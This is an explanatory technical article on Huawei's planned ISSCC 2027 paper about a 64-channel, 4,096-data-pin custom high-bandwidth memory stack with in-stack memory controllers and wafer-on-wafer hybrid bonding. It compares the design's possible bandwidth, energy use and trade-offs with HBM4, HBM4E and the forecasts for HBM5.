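# Huawei's 4,096-bit high-bandwidth memory design for ISSCC 2027

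## What Huawei will present and how high-bandwidth memory works

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, phones and AI processors, plans to present a new memory design in San Francisco on 16 February 2027. The design is a kind of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a vertical stack of DRAM chips (the ordinary working memory of computers) that sits beside a processor and exchanges data with it over a very wide connection. Huawei's version has 4,096 data pins, twice the 2,048 in HBM4, the generation the South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce.

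Huawei will present the memory at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), a yearly meeting where chip designers show new circuits. ISSCC's *Program Overview* schedules the technical papers for 15, 16 and 17 February 2027. The IEEE, the engineers' association behind the conference, published a draft programme on 23 November 2026, and almost everything publicly known about the memory comes from one entry in it. According to *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示五层混合键合HBM、逻辑芯片3D堆叠等先进技术* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the paper's title begins "A 64-Channel 4096-DQ Custom HBM with Memory Controllers and 5-Layer Wafer ...". Huawei employees in Shenzhen wrote the paper, and their talk starts at 4:00 p.m. Huawei has three other papers in the programme that day, on a flagship phone processor with stacked logic, a stacked voltage regulator for AI processors, and a timing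 circuit for fast wired links.

Bloomberg reported on the memory on 26 November. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) briefly summarises that story and adds that it did not establish how close the technology is to commercial production. Chinese business media covered the conference entry the same day. 李 (2026) wrote *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战* for the financial news outlet Yicai, and Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026) is a shorter English version by the same reporter. 王 (2026) wrote *华为定制HBM方案曝光* for the newspaper National Business Daily. These Chinese reports all work from the conference programme, and none quotes anyone at Huawei about the paper. The news is a conference listing, not a product launch, though 李 points out that ISSCC accepts only designs with measurements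 from real silicon.

The listing drew this much attention because Chinese companies have trouble buying HBM. According to figures from the market researcher Counterpoint, cited by 王, SK hynix took about 50% of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18% (the shares add up to more than 100% because of rounding). TechNode reports that US export rules keep all three from supplying Chinese customers.

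### Why AI processors wait for data

An AI processor can do arithmetic far faster than most memory can supply it with numbers. For example, a language model with 100 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts) fills 100 gigabytes if each weight takes up one byte. To produce one token (a word or a piece of a word) for one user, the processor has to read every weight and perform about two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. Reading the weights takes 20 milliseconds if the memory delivers 5 terabytes a second, but the arithmetic takes only 0.2 milliseconds if the processor can do a thousand trillion operations a second. The processor is therefore idle about 99% of the time, so doubling the memory's speed would nearly double the output, while doubling the processor's speed would hardly help.

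Operators reduce the problem by serving many users at once, because one pass over the weights can then produce a token for each user. But each conversation also creates its own data, which the processor must reread for every new token, and long conversations create a lot of it. The gap also affects training, but less so, because training reuses each number more often.

Engineers call this the memory wall. An SK hynix executive has described it as the most critical obstacle to the advancement of AI today. SK hynix sells high-bandwidth memory, which is meant to ease the problem, so the claim may be slightly exaggerated, but the arithmetic above supports it at least for text generation.

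The two main ways to get more data out of a memory each second, 王 explains, are to make each data pin faster and to add pins. HBM gets the high bandwidth in its name from its large number of pins. A DDR5 module, the kind that plugs into a desktop computer or server, has 64 data lines, and a single HBM4 stack has 32 times as many. That many lines will not fit on an ordinary circuit board, so HBM is built the way it is to put them somewhere else.

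### How a stack fits together

DRAM stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. To make HBM, a manufacturer cuts vertical holes into DRAM wafers and fills them with metal. These through-silicon vias (TSVs) carry signals and power straight through a chip to the chips above and below it. The manufacturer also grinds the wafers thin, because a stack of full-thickness chips would be far too tall to sit beside a processor, and adds microbumps, small balls of solder that join each layer to the next. ServeTheHome, a site that covers server hardware, lists TSVs, microbumps, thinning and stacking as the key features of SK hynix's HBM.

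The base die is at the bottom of the stack and links the DRAM layers to the processor. It receives commands, passes them to the correct layer and drives the returning data out of the stack. In a standard design, it stores none of the user's data. *Scaling the Memory Wall*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes stacks with eight or twelve DRAM layers on top of a base die, for a total of nine or thirteen layers. Huawei's "5-Layer" design would therefore have four layers for storage if the five include a base die, and five if they don't.

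The memory stack and the processor both sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon (or a similar material) with much finer wiring than a circuit board can carry. The thousands of lines connecting the two run through the interposer and are only millimetres long, so moving each bit takes less energy.

A single read in a standard HBM system goes as follows.

1. The memory controller, a circuit on the processor, turns a request for data into a timed series of DRAM commands.
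2. The commands cross the interposer to the base die, which sends them up the TSVs to the layer that holds the data.
3. That layer opens a row of capacitors in one of its banks, which are blocks of memory cells that can work separately. Amplifiers sense which capacitors hold charge and which do not.
4. The layer picks the requested bits out of the row and sends them down the TSVs to the base die.
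5. The base die puts the bits on its data pins, and they cross the interposer to the processor.

All this has to happen on time on every pin at once. SemiAnalysis' report on the previous conference, *ISSCC 2026 Nvidia and Broadcom CPO*, describes how small differences between dies and between TSVs delay some signals more than others, and how the mismatch grows as stacks become taller and gain channels. Samsung added a circuit to HBM4 that measures these delays after power-up and corrects the timing channel by channel. Doubling the number of pins requires more timing correction as well as more wiring.

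### What a data pin is, and how many there have been

A data pin, or DQ, is a connection that carries one bit at a time, to the DRAM during writes and from it during reads. The name comes from chips with metal legs, but on a standard HBM stack the pin is a microbump on the underside of the base die. Commands, addresses, clock signals and power need separate connections, so a stack has many more contacts than data pins.

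The interface width, given in bits, is the number of data pins that work in parallel. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, fixed it at 1,024 in the first HBM standard of 2013, and it stayed there through HBM3E, the fifth generation. Over those years, makers increased bandwidth chiefly by speeding up each pin. JEDEC's HBM4 standard, published in April 2025, doubled the width to 2,048 bits and divided it into 32 channels, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026), a report from a Japanese phone and gadget site. HBM3 had 16 channels, each a group of data pins and memory banks that takes commands independently of the others. HBM4E, the faster successor to HBM4, keeps the 2,048-bit width, according to 박 (2026), in *[단독] 삼성전자 HBM4E, 핀당 17Gbps 구현…6개월 만에 최고속도 경신*, an article on Samsung's own paper for the conference.

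| Memory | Data pins per stack | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| HBM, HBM2, HBM2E | 1,024 | 8 |
| HBM3, HBM3E | 1,024 | 16 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 32 |
| Huawei's design | 4,096 | 64 |

JEDEC took twelve years to double the width of the memory interface once. Huawei's design doubles it again less than two years after that wider standard appeared. It can do so partly because it does not have to fit any other company's processor, while a JEDEC standard has to suit several memory makers and many buyers.

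### The title, phrase by phrase

With these parts in hand, the paper's title becomes readable. Each of its phrases has a fairly definite meaning.

- "64-Channel": the memory has 64 groups of pins and banks that can each work on a different request at the same time.
- "4096-DQ": 4,096 pins carry data, twice as many as in HBM4.
- "Custom HBM": the base die or the interface follows the needs of one customer and departs from the common standard.
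- "with Memory Controllers": the design includes the circuits that turn a processor's requests into DRAM commands, which in a standard system belong to the processor.
- "5-Layer": the stack contains five thinned pieces of silicon.
- "Wafer-on-Wafer": Huawei, or whoever makes the memory, joins whole wafers first and cuts them into chips afterwards.
- "Hybrid Bonding": the layers meet directly, copper to copper and insulator to insulator, with no solder between them.

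"Custom" is the vaguest of these terms, and also the most fashionable. At Hot Chips, a chip conference in August 2026, Samsung argued for moving more logic and customer-specific functions into the base die, as Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung pushes HBM toward logic, SK Hynix targets packaging at Hot Chips* for the trade paper DIGITIMES. SK hynix also plans to go beyond standard HBM and offer versions for particular customers. Samsung has another paper in the ISSCC programme, after Huawei's, on an interface circuit for custom HBM, according to 李. Huawei is therefore not alone in departing from the standard, but it is unusual for a designer of AI processors, rather than a memory company, to present the memory.

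李 describes custom HBM as a way to develop memory and processor together, so that the interface suits one particular chip. That would appeal to such a designer, but the resulting memory may not suit other chips.

### Twice the width is not twice the density

Some coverage has turned the 4,096 pins into a claim about density. According to TechNode's summary of the Bloomberg story, the design has "twice the data-pin density" of the chips that Samsung and SK hynix mass-produce. The headline of Sky News Arabia's *ذاكرة صينية بكثافة مضاعفة.. هواوي تستهدف عرش سامسونغ و"إس كي هاينكس"* (2026) doesn't mention pins and describes a Chinese memory with doubled density.

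The title does not support either version, because density is the number of pins per unit area and the title gives no area. If Huawei fits its 4,096 pins into the area occupied by the 2,048 data pins of an HBM4 stack, the density doubles. The distance between neighbouring pins then has to shrink by about 29%, because density rises with the inverse square of that distance. If the pins occupy 1.5 times that area, the density rises by a third, and if they occupy twice the area, it stays the same. Any of these is possible, because a custom design need not keep to the standard's dimensions. The title also does not indicate where in the package the 4,096 connections sit, which matters because contacts between bonded layers can be much closer together than solder bumps on an interposer.

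The Arabic headline could also mislead readers about the memory's density. Engineers usually use "density" to mean how many bits a memory stores per chip or per square millimetre, and the programme entry contains no information about either.

Some connections in Huawei's stack are quite likely closer together than those in today's HBM. 王 explains that hybrid bonding allows smaller spacing than microbumps, which is one of the main reasons to use it. But this is an inference from the manufacturing method, and it doesn't establish a twofold difference. As すまほん!! correctly puts it, the interface width and the number of channels are both double those of the HBM4 standard, and twice as many paths can in theory move twice as much data at the same speed.

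### What Huawei has not disclosed

Public information doesn't show whether the design runs at the same speed. The paper's title doesn't include a per-pin data rate, so the bandwidth can't be calculated. It also doesn't include capacity or power consumption.

The title of Huawei's HBM paper gives only the numbers of channels, pins and layers. Other entries in the programme include performance figures. Samsung's paper describes a 48-gigabyte HBM4E with 17 gigabits per second on each pin, Yicai Global reports. Multiplying that pin speed by the known width gives the peak bandwidth. The title of Huawei's paper on the voltage regulator includes a current of 33 amperes and a saving of 59 watts. The lack of a speed in the HBM title is thin evidence that the speed is unimpressive, since the title of Huawei's phone-processor paper has no performance figure either.

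According to 李, the programme also omits the make-up of the five layers and the configuration of the memory controllers. Analogy with a standard stack suggests four layers of DRAM on one layer of logic. The wording would also fit five layers of DRAM on a separate base die, or three layers of DRAM and two of logic. How much data the memory could hold differs considerably among these arrangements.

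It is also not public who made the silicon. Both IT之家 and 李 list Huawei's Shenzhen team as the authors and mention no memory maker or chip foundry alongside it. One company may have both fabricated the DRAM and bonded the wafers, or different companies may have done each step.

The title does not identify which processor the memory is for. The obvious candidate is Huawei's Ascend line of AI processors, for which Huawei announced HBM it had designed itself in September 2025. 王 cautions that it is still unclear whether that memory is directly linked to the five-layer design.

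## How 4,096 data pins translate into bandwidth

A memory stack's peak bandwidth is its number of data pins multiplied by the number of bits each pin carries per second.

bandwidth in gigabytes per second = data pins × per-pin rate in gigabits per second ÷ 8

JEDEC's HBM4 standard allows up to 8 gigabits per second (Gb/s) on each of 2,048 pins, according to JEDEC's announcement on Business Wire. That makes up to 16,384 Gb/s for the whole stack. Dividing by eight to convert bits to bytes gives 2,048 gigabytes per second, or about 2.05 terabytes per second (TB/s).

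Some accounts put the standard's limit at 6.4 Gb/s. *ISSCC 2026*, the SemiAnalysis report on the last conference (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026), gives that rate with a bandwidth of about 2 TB/s, but 2,048 pins at 6.4 Gb/s provide only 1.64 TB/s. The 6.4 Gb/s figure probably dates from a draft of the standard. Wccftech's *JEDEC Moving Towards HBM4 Spec Finalization* describes it as an initial speed that JEDEC had agreed on while talks about higher ones continued.

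Memory makers have gone well beyond the standard. At ISSCC 2026, Samsung presented an HBM4 stack whose pins reach 13 Gb/s, and Micron's product page, *High-bandwidth memory*, lists more than 11 Gb/s for its HBM4. 권 (2026) reports in *삼성·SK하이닉스, 美 핫칩스서 차세대 HBM 기술 맞대결* that SK hynix has supplied samples of the faster HBM4E that run at up to 16 Gb/s. In June, Mujtaba (2026) wrote in *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex* that the resulting 4 TB/s was a record. The record may not last, because the HBM4E in Samsung's ISSCC 2027 paper runs at 17 Gb/s.

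All of these memories have 2,048 data pins. The last column of the table shows how fast each pin would have to run in a 4,096-pin memory with the same bandwidth.

| Memory | Per-pin rate | Peak bandwidth | Matching rate on 4,096 pins |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 standard | 8 Gb/s | 2.05 TB/s | 4 Gb/s |
| Micron HBM4 | over 11 Gb/s | over 2.8 TB/s | about 5.5 Gb/s |
| Samsung HBM4 | 13 Gb/s | 3.3 TB/s | 6.5 Gb/s |
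| SK hynix HBM4E | 16 Gb/s | 4.1 TB/s | 8 Gb/s |
| Samsung HBM4E | 17 Gb/s | 4.35 TB/s | 8.5 Gb/s |

The matching rate is always half the rival's rate, because Huawei's design has twice the pins.

Several of these rates are maximums that customers may not get in daily use. Samsung's HBM4 runs stably at 11.7 Gb/s, according to 권, which gives 3.0 TB/s instead of 3.3. Samsung shipped its first HBM4E samples in May 2026 and described 14 Gb/s as their stable speed and 16 Gb/s as the upper end, in a release reproduced in Semicon Leaders Asia's *Samsung Ships Industry's First 12-Layer HBM4E Samples to Strengthen AI Memory Leadership*. Huawei would need only 7 Gb/s to match a stack running at 14 Gb/s. The 17 Gb/s in the conference paper is probably more than a laboratory demonstration, since 박 reports that Nvidia asked Samsung for 17 to 18 Gb/s, although it is unclear whether the memory in the paper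 is the one Samsung is developing for Nvidia.

The formula gives the theoretical peak bandwidth of each product. Real programs get somewhat less because DRAM sometimes has to pause to refresh its capacitors or open a new row.

### Double the width does not establish double the bandwidth

Huawei has not disclosed the data rate per pin, so the stack's total bandwidth can't be calculated. With 4,096 pins, each additional gigabit per second per pin adds 512 gigabytes per second. At 2 Gb/s per pin, the stack would deliver about 1 TB/s, half of what the HBM4 standard allows. At 4 Gb/s, it would match the standard. It would have twice the bandwidth of its fastest rival, Samsung's HBM4E, which has half as many pins, only if each pin ran at 17 Gb/s, for a total of 8.7 TB/s.

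The paper's title is compatible with all of these rates. The highest would be very surprising from a company with no record as a DRAM maker, since Samsung needed several generations of HBM to reach it. The lowest would make the memory too slow to be of much use. A rate in between is more likely, but that is a guess about what a sensible designer would do, with no measurement to support it.

In some proposed designs, bandwidth rises by a much smaller factor than width. TrendForce's *Samsung-Backed Vertical Die Research Reportedly Targets 10x I/O and 4x Bandwidth Gains* (2026) describes a research project that aims for ten times the connections of conventional HBM and four times the bandwidth. Each connection would carry 40% as much data as one in conventional HBM. At 40% of the pin speed of Samsung's HBM4E, Huawei's pins would run at 6.8 Gb/s and the stack would deliver about 3.5 TB/s, more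 than the best HBM4 but well below the best HBM4E.

### What a fast pin demands

HBM4 and HBM4E manufacturers have put a lot of work into raising the speed of each pin. A wider interface lets a designer avoid some of that work.

At 17 Gb/s, each bit lasts 59 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). In that time, a transistor in the base die has to pull the line to a high or low voltage, the voltage has to settle at the far end, and a receiver has to register it as a one or a zero. The line's resistance and capacitance smear each bit into the next, and neighbouring lines add noise. Engineers judge the result by overlaying many bits on one plot, where a clean signal leaves an open space in the middle called the eye. The eye shrinks as the data rate rises. At 8.5 Gb/s, each bit lasts 118 picoseconds, so the same smearing and timing errors do much less harm.

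Samsung's HBM4E includes circuits to detect these problems. 박 describes an "eye monitor" that checks signal quality and a detector that catches momentary drops in the supply voltage. Both let Samsung test signals and power while the chips are still part of a wafer. At even higher speeds, the wiring between memory and processor may also need active circuits, which conventional interposers lack. KAIST Teralab, a laboratory at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, expects future interposers to contain repeaters, which refresh a weakened signal, and equalizers, which undo some of the smearing.

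Higher speed also requires better transistors. Through HBM3E, Samsung made the base die on the same kind of process as the DRAM layers, which suits memory cells better than fast logic. For HBM4 it switched to its 4-nanometre logic process, whose smaller transistors allow higher speed at lower power, Ahmad and colleagues explain. The die also has room for a test engine that can issue any standard memory command at full interface speed, so Samsung can find timing faults before shipping the stack.

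Besides its work on the base die, Samsung quadrupled the number of through-silicon vias and added a circuit that adjusts transistors in the DRAM layers to even out differences between them. Samsung credits these two changes in its paper with getting the pins to 13 Gb/s. The automatic timing correction described in the previous section raised the rate from 7.8 to 9.4 Gb/s by itself. A memory with 4,096 pins could match the bandwidth of the HBM4 standard, or even of Micron's HBM4, at rates below the 7.8 Gb/s that Samsung had before that correction. Huawei might still need such circuits because it has more channels to synchronize, but its margins for error could be wider.

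### Voltage and energy per bit

The other argument for slow pins, that they save energy, is easy to overstate. Each time a line switches from low to high, the driver charges the line's capacitance, which takes energy roughly proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage, regardless of speed. If the voltage and the wires stay the same, 4,096 pins at 8.5 Gb/s use about as much switching energy as 2,048 pins at 17 Gb/s, because they move the same number of bits.

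The saving comes from slower pins, which can often work at a lower voltage and may do without some of the correction circuits that fast ones require. In Samsung's measurements, its HBM4 reached 11 Gb/s with a core voltage below 1 volt, according to Ahmad and colleagues, but needed a higher voltage for 13 Gb/s.

Switching energy per bit depends on the square of the voltage, so small reductions matter. The HBM4 standard lets manufacturers choose 0.7, 0.75, 0.8 or 0.9 volts for the data lines. Going from 0.9 to 0.7 volts cuts the switching energy per bit by about 40%. By the same calculation, Samsung's change from 1.1 volts in HBM3E to 0.75 volts in HBM4 cuts it by about 54%.

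The whole stack gains less than that because reading the cells and moving bits between layers also takes energy. Digital Today reports that Samsung's HBM4 is about 40% more energy-efficient than the previous generation. Micron reports a 20% improvement for its HBM4 at similar speeds, measured in picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit.

A stack that delivers 4.35 TB/s moves almost 35 trillion bits a second, so every picojoule per bit adds about 35 watts. For an accelerator with eight such stacks, that adds up to about 280 watts. Choi Jang-seok, Samsung's head of memory product planning, has called reducing the energy needed to move one bit the ultimate goal of stacking chips in three dimensions (Money Today, *Memory semiconductor limits surpassed by 'Technology Samsung'*, 2026).

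Faster memory can also be more efficient. According to 권, SK hynix's HBM4E is faster than its HBM4 and over 20% more energy-efficient. A better manufacturing process can both raise speed and reduce power use. A manufacturer limited to an older process has less room to improve either, so it has more reason to use more pins and run each one slower.

### Why Huawei might have chosen width

The most plausible explanation for Huawei's 4,096 pins is that a wider interface can deliver the same bandwidth at a lower speed per pin. How HBM works generally lends this some support, since SemiAnalysis notes that the wide interface gives HBM its bandwidth even with mediocre signalling speeds. Huawei, which US export rules cut off from the most advanced foundries, could widen the interface further. With 4,096 pins, it would match the bandwidth of the HBM4 standard at 4 Gb/s per pin, a rate that is undemanding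 for the base die.

But this explanation has a weakness, because fast pins do not strictly require the newest logic process. SK hynix has its HBM4 base die made on TSMC's N12, a process several generations older than Samsung's 4-nanometre one, and Micron uses its own technology. Ahmad and colleagues describe both as cheaper than Samsung's choice, yet Micron still gets more than 11 Gb/s from its pins. So a company without access to 4-nanometre manufacturing could in principle build a competitive 2,048-pin stack if it had DRAM layers good enough to keep up and the experience to tune it all, though Huawei may be short of those as well.

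Samsung's plans also show that a wide interface doesn't necessarily compensate for slow pins. Samsung may well double the number of pins in its next generation even though it has both the advanced process and the experience. Huawei might simply want as much bandwidth as it can get and have found that hybrid bonding makes extra connections inexpensive to add. The pin count alone can't show whether Huawei is compensating for slow pins or wants both width and speed. The per-pin rate will help to settle this in February, if Huawei includes it. A rate of 5 Gb/s would suggest compensation, and 12 Gb/s would not.

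### What width costs

Adding data pins has drawbacks, which is why the industry did not double their number until HBM4. The most visible drawback is the extra wiring. According to SemiAnalysis, every data pin needs its own wire to the processor, with further wires for power and control, so an HBM3E stack already needed more than a thousand. A 4,096-pin stack connected in the same way would need more than four thousand.

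These wires all have to leave from the processor's edge, where space is scarce. HBM usually occupies only two of the four edges, because the other two carry connections to the rest of the system. Doubling the number of data lines requires twice the edge length, twice the wiring layers or half the spacing. If a stack faced the processor along 10 millimetres of edge, for example, a single layer of wiring would have to fit one line every 4.9 micrometres for 2,048 lines, or every 2.4 micrometres for 4,096. Spreading the 4,096 lines over four layers would widen the spacing to about 10 micrometres, but every layer makes the interposer more expensive, and the ground lines that shield signals from each other also need room.

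Each extra data path takes up silicon inside the stack. Through-silicon vias in today's HBM sit about 40 micrometres apart, so a grid with one via per data pin covers about 3.3 square millimetres of each layer for 2,048 pins and 6.6 for 4,096, not counting vias for power. The number of vias can grow faster than the number of pins. Samsung doubled the pins between HBM3E and HBM4 but quadrupled the vias, partly to increase speed. It made room for them by moving to a newer DRAM process with smaller memory cells.

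That option matters for Huawei because a manufacturer on an older DRAM process has to give up storage instead. According to SemiAnalysis, an SK hynix DDR4 chip holds 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, while the company's HBM3 holds 0.16 because the vias take up area. A wide interface therefore makes the DRAM layers harder to build on old technology, even though it makes the base die easier. The closer spacing of hybrid bonding should reduce that difficulty.

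The base die also grows when the pin count doubles, because each pin needs a driver, a receiver and a contact. HBM chips and their interface circuits were already getting larger, according to Rißka (2026) in *HBM der Zukunft*, a report from Hot Chips. The area would still increase, but probably less than double, because slower pins can use simpler circuits.

JEDEC itself has recently gone in the opposite direction with a second version of HBM4. Shilov (2026), in *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs*, reports that SPHBM4 provides HBM4-class bandwidth over only 512 data lines, few enough for an ordinary organic substrate in place of a silicon interposer. Eastmoney's *AI内存紧缺新解法* (2026) gives the increase in the per-pin rate as 300%, or four times the original. Applied to HBM4's 8 Gb/s, that makes 32 Gb/s, and 512 lines at 32 Gb/s again give 2.05 TB/s. (Eastmoney also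 writes that SPHBM4 has a fifth of HBM4's pins. Since the data pins fall to a quarter, that figure presumably counts other contacts too.)

The same 2.05 TB/s can therefore come from 512 pins at 32 Gb/s, 2,048 at 8 Gb/s or 4,096 at 4 Gb/s. SPHBM4 uses excellent transistors so that its packaging can be simpler. If Huawei's pins are slow, its design can use less advanced transistors but needs excellent packaging. That would be reasonable for a company that can get dense bonding more easily than advanced logic, but the memory would depend heavily on whoever does the bonding.

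Some of these drawbacks could disappear if the memory controllers in Huawei's design sit inside the stack, because the 4,096 data connections may then run only between the controllers and the DRAM. The link to the processor could then have fewer wires. The formula would still give the bandwidth on the DRAM side, but the processor would get no more than its own link could carry.

### Other roads to 4,096 pins

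HBM5, the generation after HBM4E, will probably be 4,096 bits wide like Huawei's design, although some coverage overstates the evidence for this.

The most explicit forecast comes from KAIST Teralab, which published a long-range HBM roadmap in 2025. It predicts that HBM5 will arrive in 2029 with 4,096 data pins, the same per-pin rate as HBM4 and a bandwidth of 4 TB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *HBM development roadmap revealed*. 3D InCites (2025) lists HBM6 as keeping the 4,096 pins and doubling the rate to 16 Gb/s, for about 8 TB/s. HBM7 would then double the pins to 8,192. KAIST expects HBM5 to use microbumps and HBM6 to bond copper directly to copper, so in its view a stack can have 4,096 pins without hybrid bonding.

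The chip designer Marvell also expects the interface to double to 4,096 bits with HBM5, according to its senior vice president Will Chu. Marvell is closer to the business than a university laboratory, but it would profit from a shift to custom HBM, so its optimism about that market warrants some caution.

Samsung, which will build HBM5, has been less specific. It showed a mock-up in June 2026, and TrendForce's *Samsung Unveils HBM5 Model for the First Time at Computex* (2026) puts mass production at around 2028. TrendForce's *Samsung Unveils Memory Roadmap at SEMICON* (2026) reports that in September Choi announced a target of twice the performance of HBM4E and 20% more performance per watt. Together, these targets imply that a stack would use about two thirds more power. TrendForce's accounts of the two announcements don't include a pin count.

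Tom's Hardware inferred the figure of 4,096 for Samsung's HBM5 in *Samsung teases new HBM5 with twice the performance of HBM4E*, arguing that Samsung will have to double the pins because doubling the per-pin rate within one generation is barely realistic. The reasoning is sound but not conclusive. Starting from 17 Gb/s, a 2,048-pin HBM5 would need 34 Gb/s per pin to double the bandwidth. SPHBM4 shows that rates of this order are conceivable on a few hundred lines, but not that they are conceivable on two thousand.

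The article's own estimate of around 4 TB/s for HBM5 is harder to accept. That is double the HBM4 standard, but HBM4E parts already reach it. Twice the bandwidth of Samsung's HBM4E would be about 8.7 TB/s. The KAIST forecast is also outdated. It was based on 8 Gb/s per pin in 2029, but manufacturers have since reached the same 4 TB/s with half as many pins, each running twice as fast.

Samsung is also working on speed. It will make the HBM5 base die on a 2-nanometre process. Wang (2026), in *Samsung to use 2nm process for HBM5 base die*, links this decision to the pressure that faster HBM puts on logic performance, power efficiency and heat. Farooqui (2026), in *Samsung's next AI memory chip leverages its 2nm process*, reports an expected speed gain of more than 50%. If that gain is per pin, doubling the number of pins too would triple the bandwidth, which is more than Samsung has promised.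 Either the 50% describes something else, such as the logic inside the base die, or Samsung could reach its target with fewer than 4,096 pins.

The HBM5 standard is not finished, so the question remains open. JEDEC typically settles a standard's key points one to one and a half years before commercial production, a source told DIGITIMES, so production in 2028 would require decisions by the end of 2027 at the latest. Later dates are tentative. heise's *15,000 watts* cautions that KAIST's roadmap sets out technical challenges rather than precise release predictions.

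If the forecasts hold, Huawei will have shown a 4,096-pin stack one to two years before its rivals mass-produce one. This comparison favors Huawei because it measures a conference paper against mass production, and it leaves out speed. An HBM5 stack with 4,096 pins and twice the bandwidth of Samsung's HBM4E would run at 17 Gb/s per pin. Huawei's stack has the same number of pins, so it would have to reach the same rate to match that bandwidth.

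## Sixty-four channels and memory controllers inside the stack

Huawei's design divides its 4,096 data pins among 64 channels, or 64 pins per channel if all channels are equally wide, as they are in standard HBM. HBM4 has 32 channels of 64 pins each, so Huawei appears to have doubled the number of channels and kept their width.

JEDEC also doubled the number of channels in HBM4 and kept each one 64 bits wide. HBM3 had gained its extra channels by halving their width from 128 bits, according to *Scaling DRAM Technology to Meet Future Demands* (Woo, Elsasser and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial by engineers from Samsung and the memory-interface company Rambus. Each 64-bit channel consists of two 32-bit pseudo-channels, which share command wires but transfer data separately. A pseudo-channel sends eight bits in a row on each of its 32 pins, so one read delivers 32 bytes. If Huawei had kept 32 channels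 and made each twice as wide, a read of the same length would deliver 64 bytes, and a program that needed only 32 would waste half the bandwidth.

The number of channels is also weak evidence that the five layers are four of DRAM on one of logic. Sixty-four channels divide evenly among four DRAM layers, with 16 on each, but not among three or five. However, a designer can also run every channel vertically through all the layers, and then any number of layers works.

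### Banks, rows and scattered requests

Each channel contains many banks, and a bank can have only one row of cells open at a time. Opening a row connects one to two kilobytes of cells to a strip of sense amplifiers, which hold the values and write them back. Further reads from an open row are quick. A request for another row in the same bank must wait while the bank closes the first row and opens the second. In DDR5, the full cycle takes about 48 nanoseconds.

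A language model that reads its weights in order uses most of each row it opens. A program that reads scattered 32-byte pieces uses only 2 or 3% of each row and waits for a full cycle every time it returns to the same bank. Recommender systems, which look up individual users and products, tend to read memory this way. Serving many conversations at once also scatters requests to some extent.

With scattered requests, a single bank delivers 32 bytes every 48 nanoseconds, or about 0.67 gigabytes per second. Reaching the 2,048 gigabytes per second of the HBM4 standard in this way would take about 3,070 banks working at once. (HBM's cycle time differs somewhat from DDR5's, but the order of magnitude is right.)

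The banks in a pseudo-channel take turns using its shared data pins. Woo and colleagues give a rule of thumb for random requests: the number of banks needed is roughly the row cycle time divided by the minimum interval between row openings in different banks or between their data transfers, whichever is longer. At 8 Gb/s, a 32-byte read occupies the pins for one nanosecond, so about 48 banks are needed to keep them busy. If Huawei's pins run at 4 Gb/s, each read takes two nanoseconds and 24 banks are enough. Both memories would have the same bandwidth and need the same total number of banks, but Huawei's would spread them over 128 pseudo-channels instead of 64, making each pseudo-channel easier to schedule.

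Faster pins do not help as much with scattered requests. Woo and colleagues simulated random reads on DDR5 and found diminishing returns from higher data rates, because some delays inside the DRAM don't shrink when the pins speed up. At 9.2 Gb/s, even 32 banks could not fully cover the row cycle.

A short stack may also avoid a delay that occurs in tall ones. In tall stacks, several groups of layers share the same channels, and the memory has to leave a minimum interval between reads from different groups. SemiAnalysis says this interval directly limits throughput for AI work, which relies on many channels in parallel. If Huawei's stack has four DRAM layers with 16 channels on each, no channel has to switch between layers, so the delay does not occur.

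More channels also have drawbacks. Each one needs its own command wires and scheduling logic, and a program whose requests go to only a few channels leaves the others idle.

### One read request, from queue to data

When a processor core needs 32 bytes that are not in its caches, the small fast memories on the processor, part of the address determines the channel, and the memory controller translates the rest into a bank, a row and a column. Designers choose this translation so that neighbouring addresses either share a row or alternate between banks that can work at the same time.

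The request then joins a queue, which the controller rarely serves in order of arrival. A request for a row that is already open can go ahead of older ones that would require closing that row. Under this rule alone, a request could wait forever, so controllers have a timer that forces old requests through. Reads usually go before writes because a core is waiting for the data. The controller saves up writes and sends them in batches because DDR5 needs roughly 17 to 28 nanoseconds to switch from writing to reading.

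A longer queue gives the controller more requests to choose from, but requests also wait longer. In simulations by Woo and colleagues, about 64 entries were enough at 6.4 Gb/s, and longer queues brought only modest gains at higher speeds.

When the request's turn comes, the controller closes any open row in the bank and sends a command to open the right one. It waits for the sense amplifiers to settle and then sends a read command with the column address. The DRAM operations take about 18 to 38 nanoseconds. Under heavy load, most of the delay comes from waiting in the queue.

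The controller also keeps the data intact. DRAM capacitors leak, so the controller regularly orders the banks to read and rewrite their rows. A bank can't serve requests during this refresh, so the controller can postpone it for a while if urgent requests are waiting, but not indefinitely. The controller also stores extra bits with the data, which it uses to check for and correct small errors when the data come back. Reliable memory is important in large systems. During 54 days of training the language model Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, Meta counted 419 unplanned interruptions, and GPU memory was the second most common cause.

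With 64 channels, Huawei needs 64 such controllers, or fewer that each handle several channels. Slow pins would make each controller simpler, because it would have fewer clock cycles to fill with other work during each row cycle. A row cycle of 48 nanoseconds lasts 78 clock cycles in DDR5 at 3.2 Gb/s and 221 at 9.2 Gb/s.

### What moves when the controller leaves the processor

In an ordinary HBM system, the controller is on the processor, next to a circuit block called the PHY (for "physical layer") that drives the wires to the memory. The base die has a matching PHY at the other end. There would be no reason to mention controllers in the title of a paper about such a memory, so "With Memory Controllers" very probably means that Huawei has put them into the stack, on a logic layer that also serves as a base die. 李 also reads the title as meaning that the controllers are part of the memory's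 architecture.

Moving the controller into the stack lets the processor request data by address instead of sending precisely timed commands to open rows and read columns. The controller issues those commands within the stack. A Samsung slide in the tutorial by Woo and colleagues shows this arrangement, with the controller on the base die and a general die-to-die link replacing the two HBM PHYs. Such a link can use fewer, faster wires, and its design doesn't depend on a particular DRAM's timing rules.

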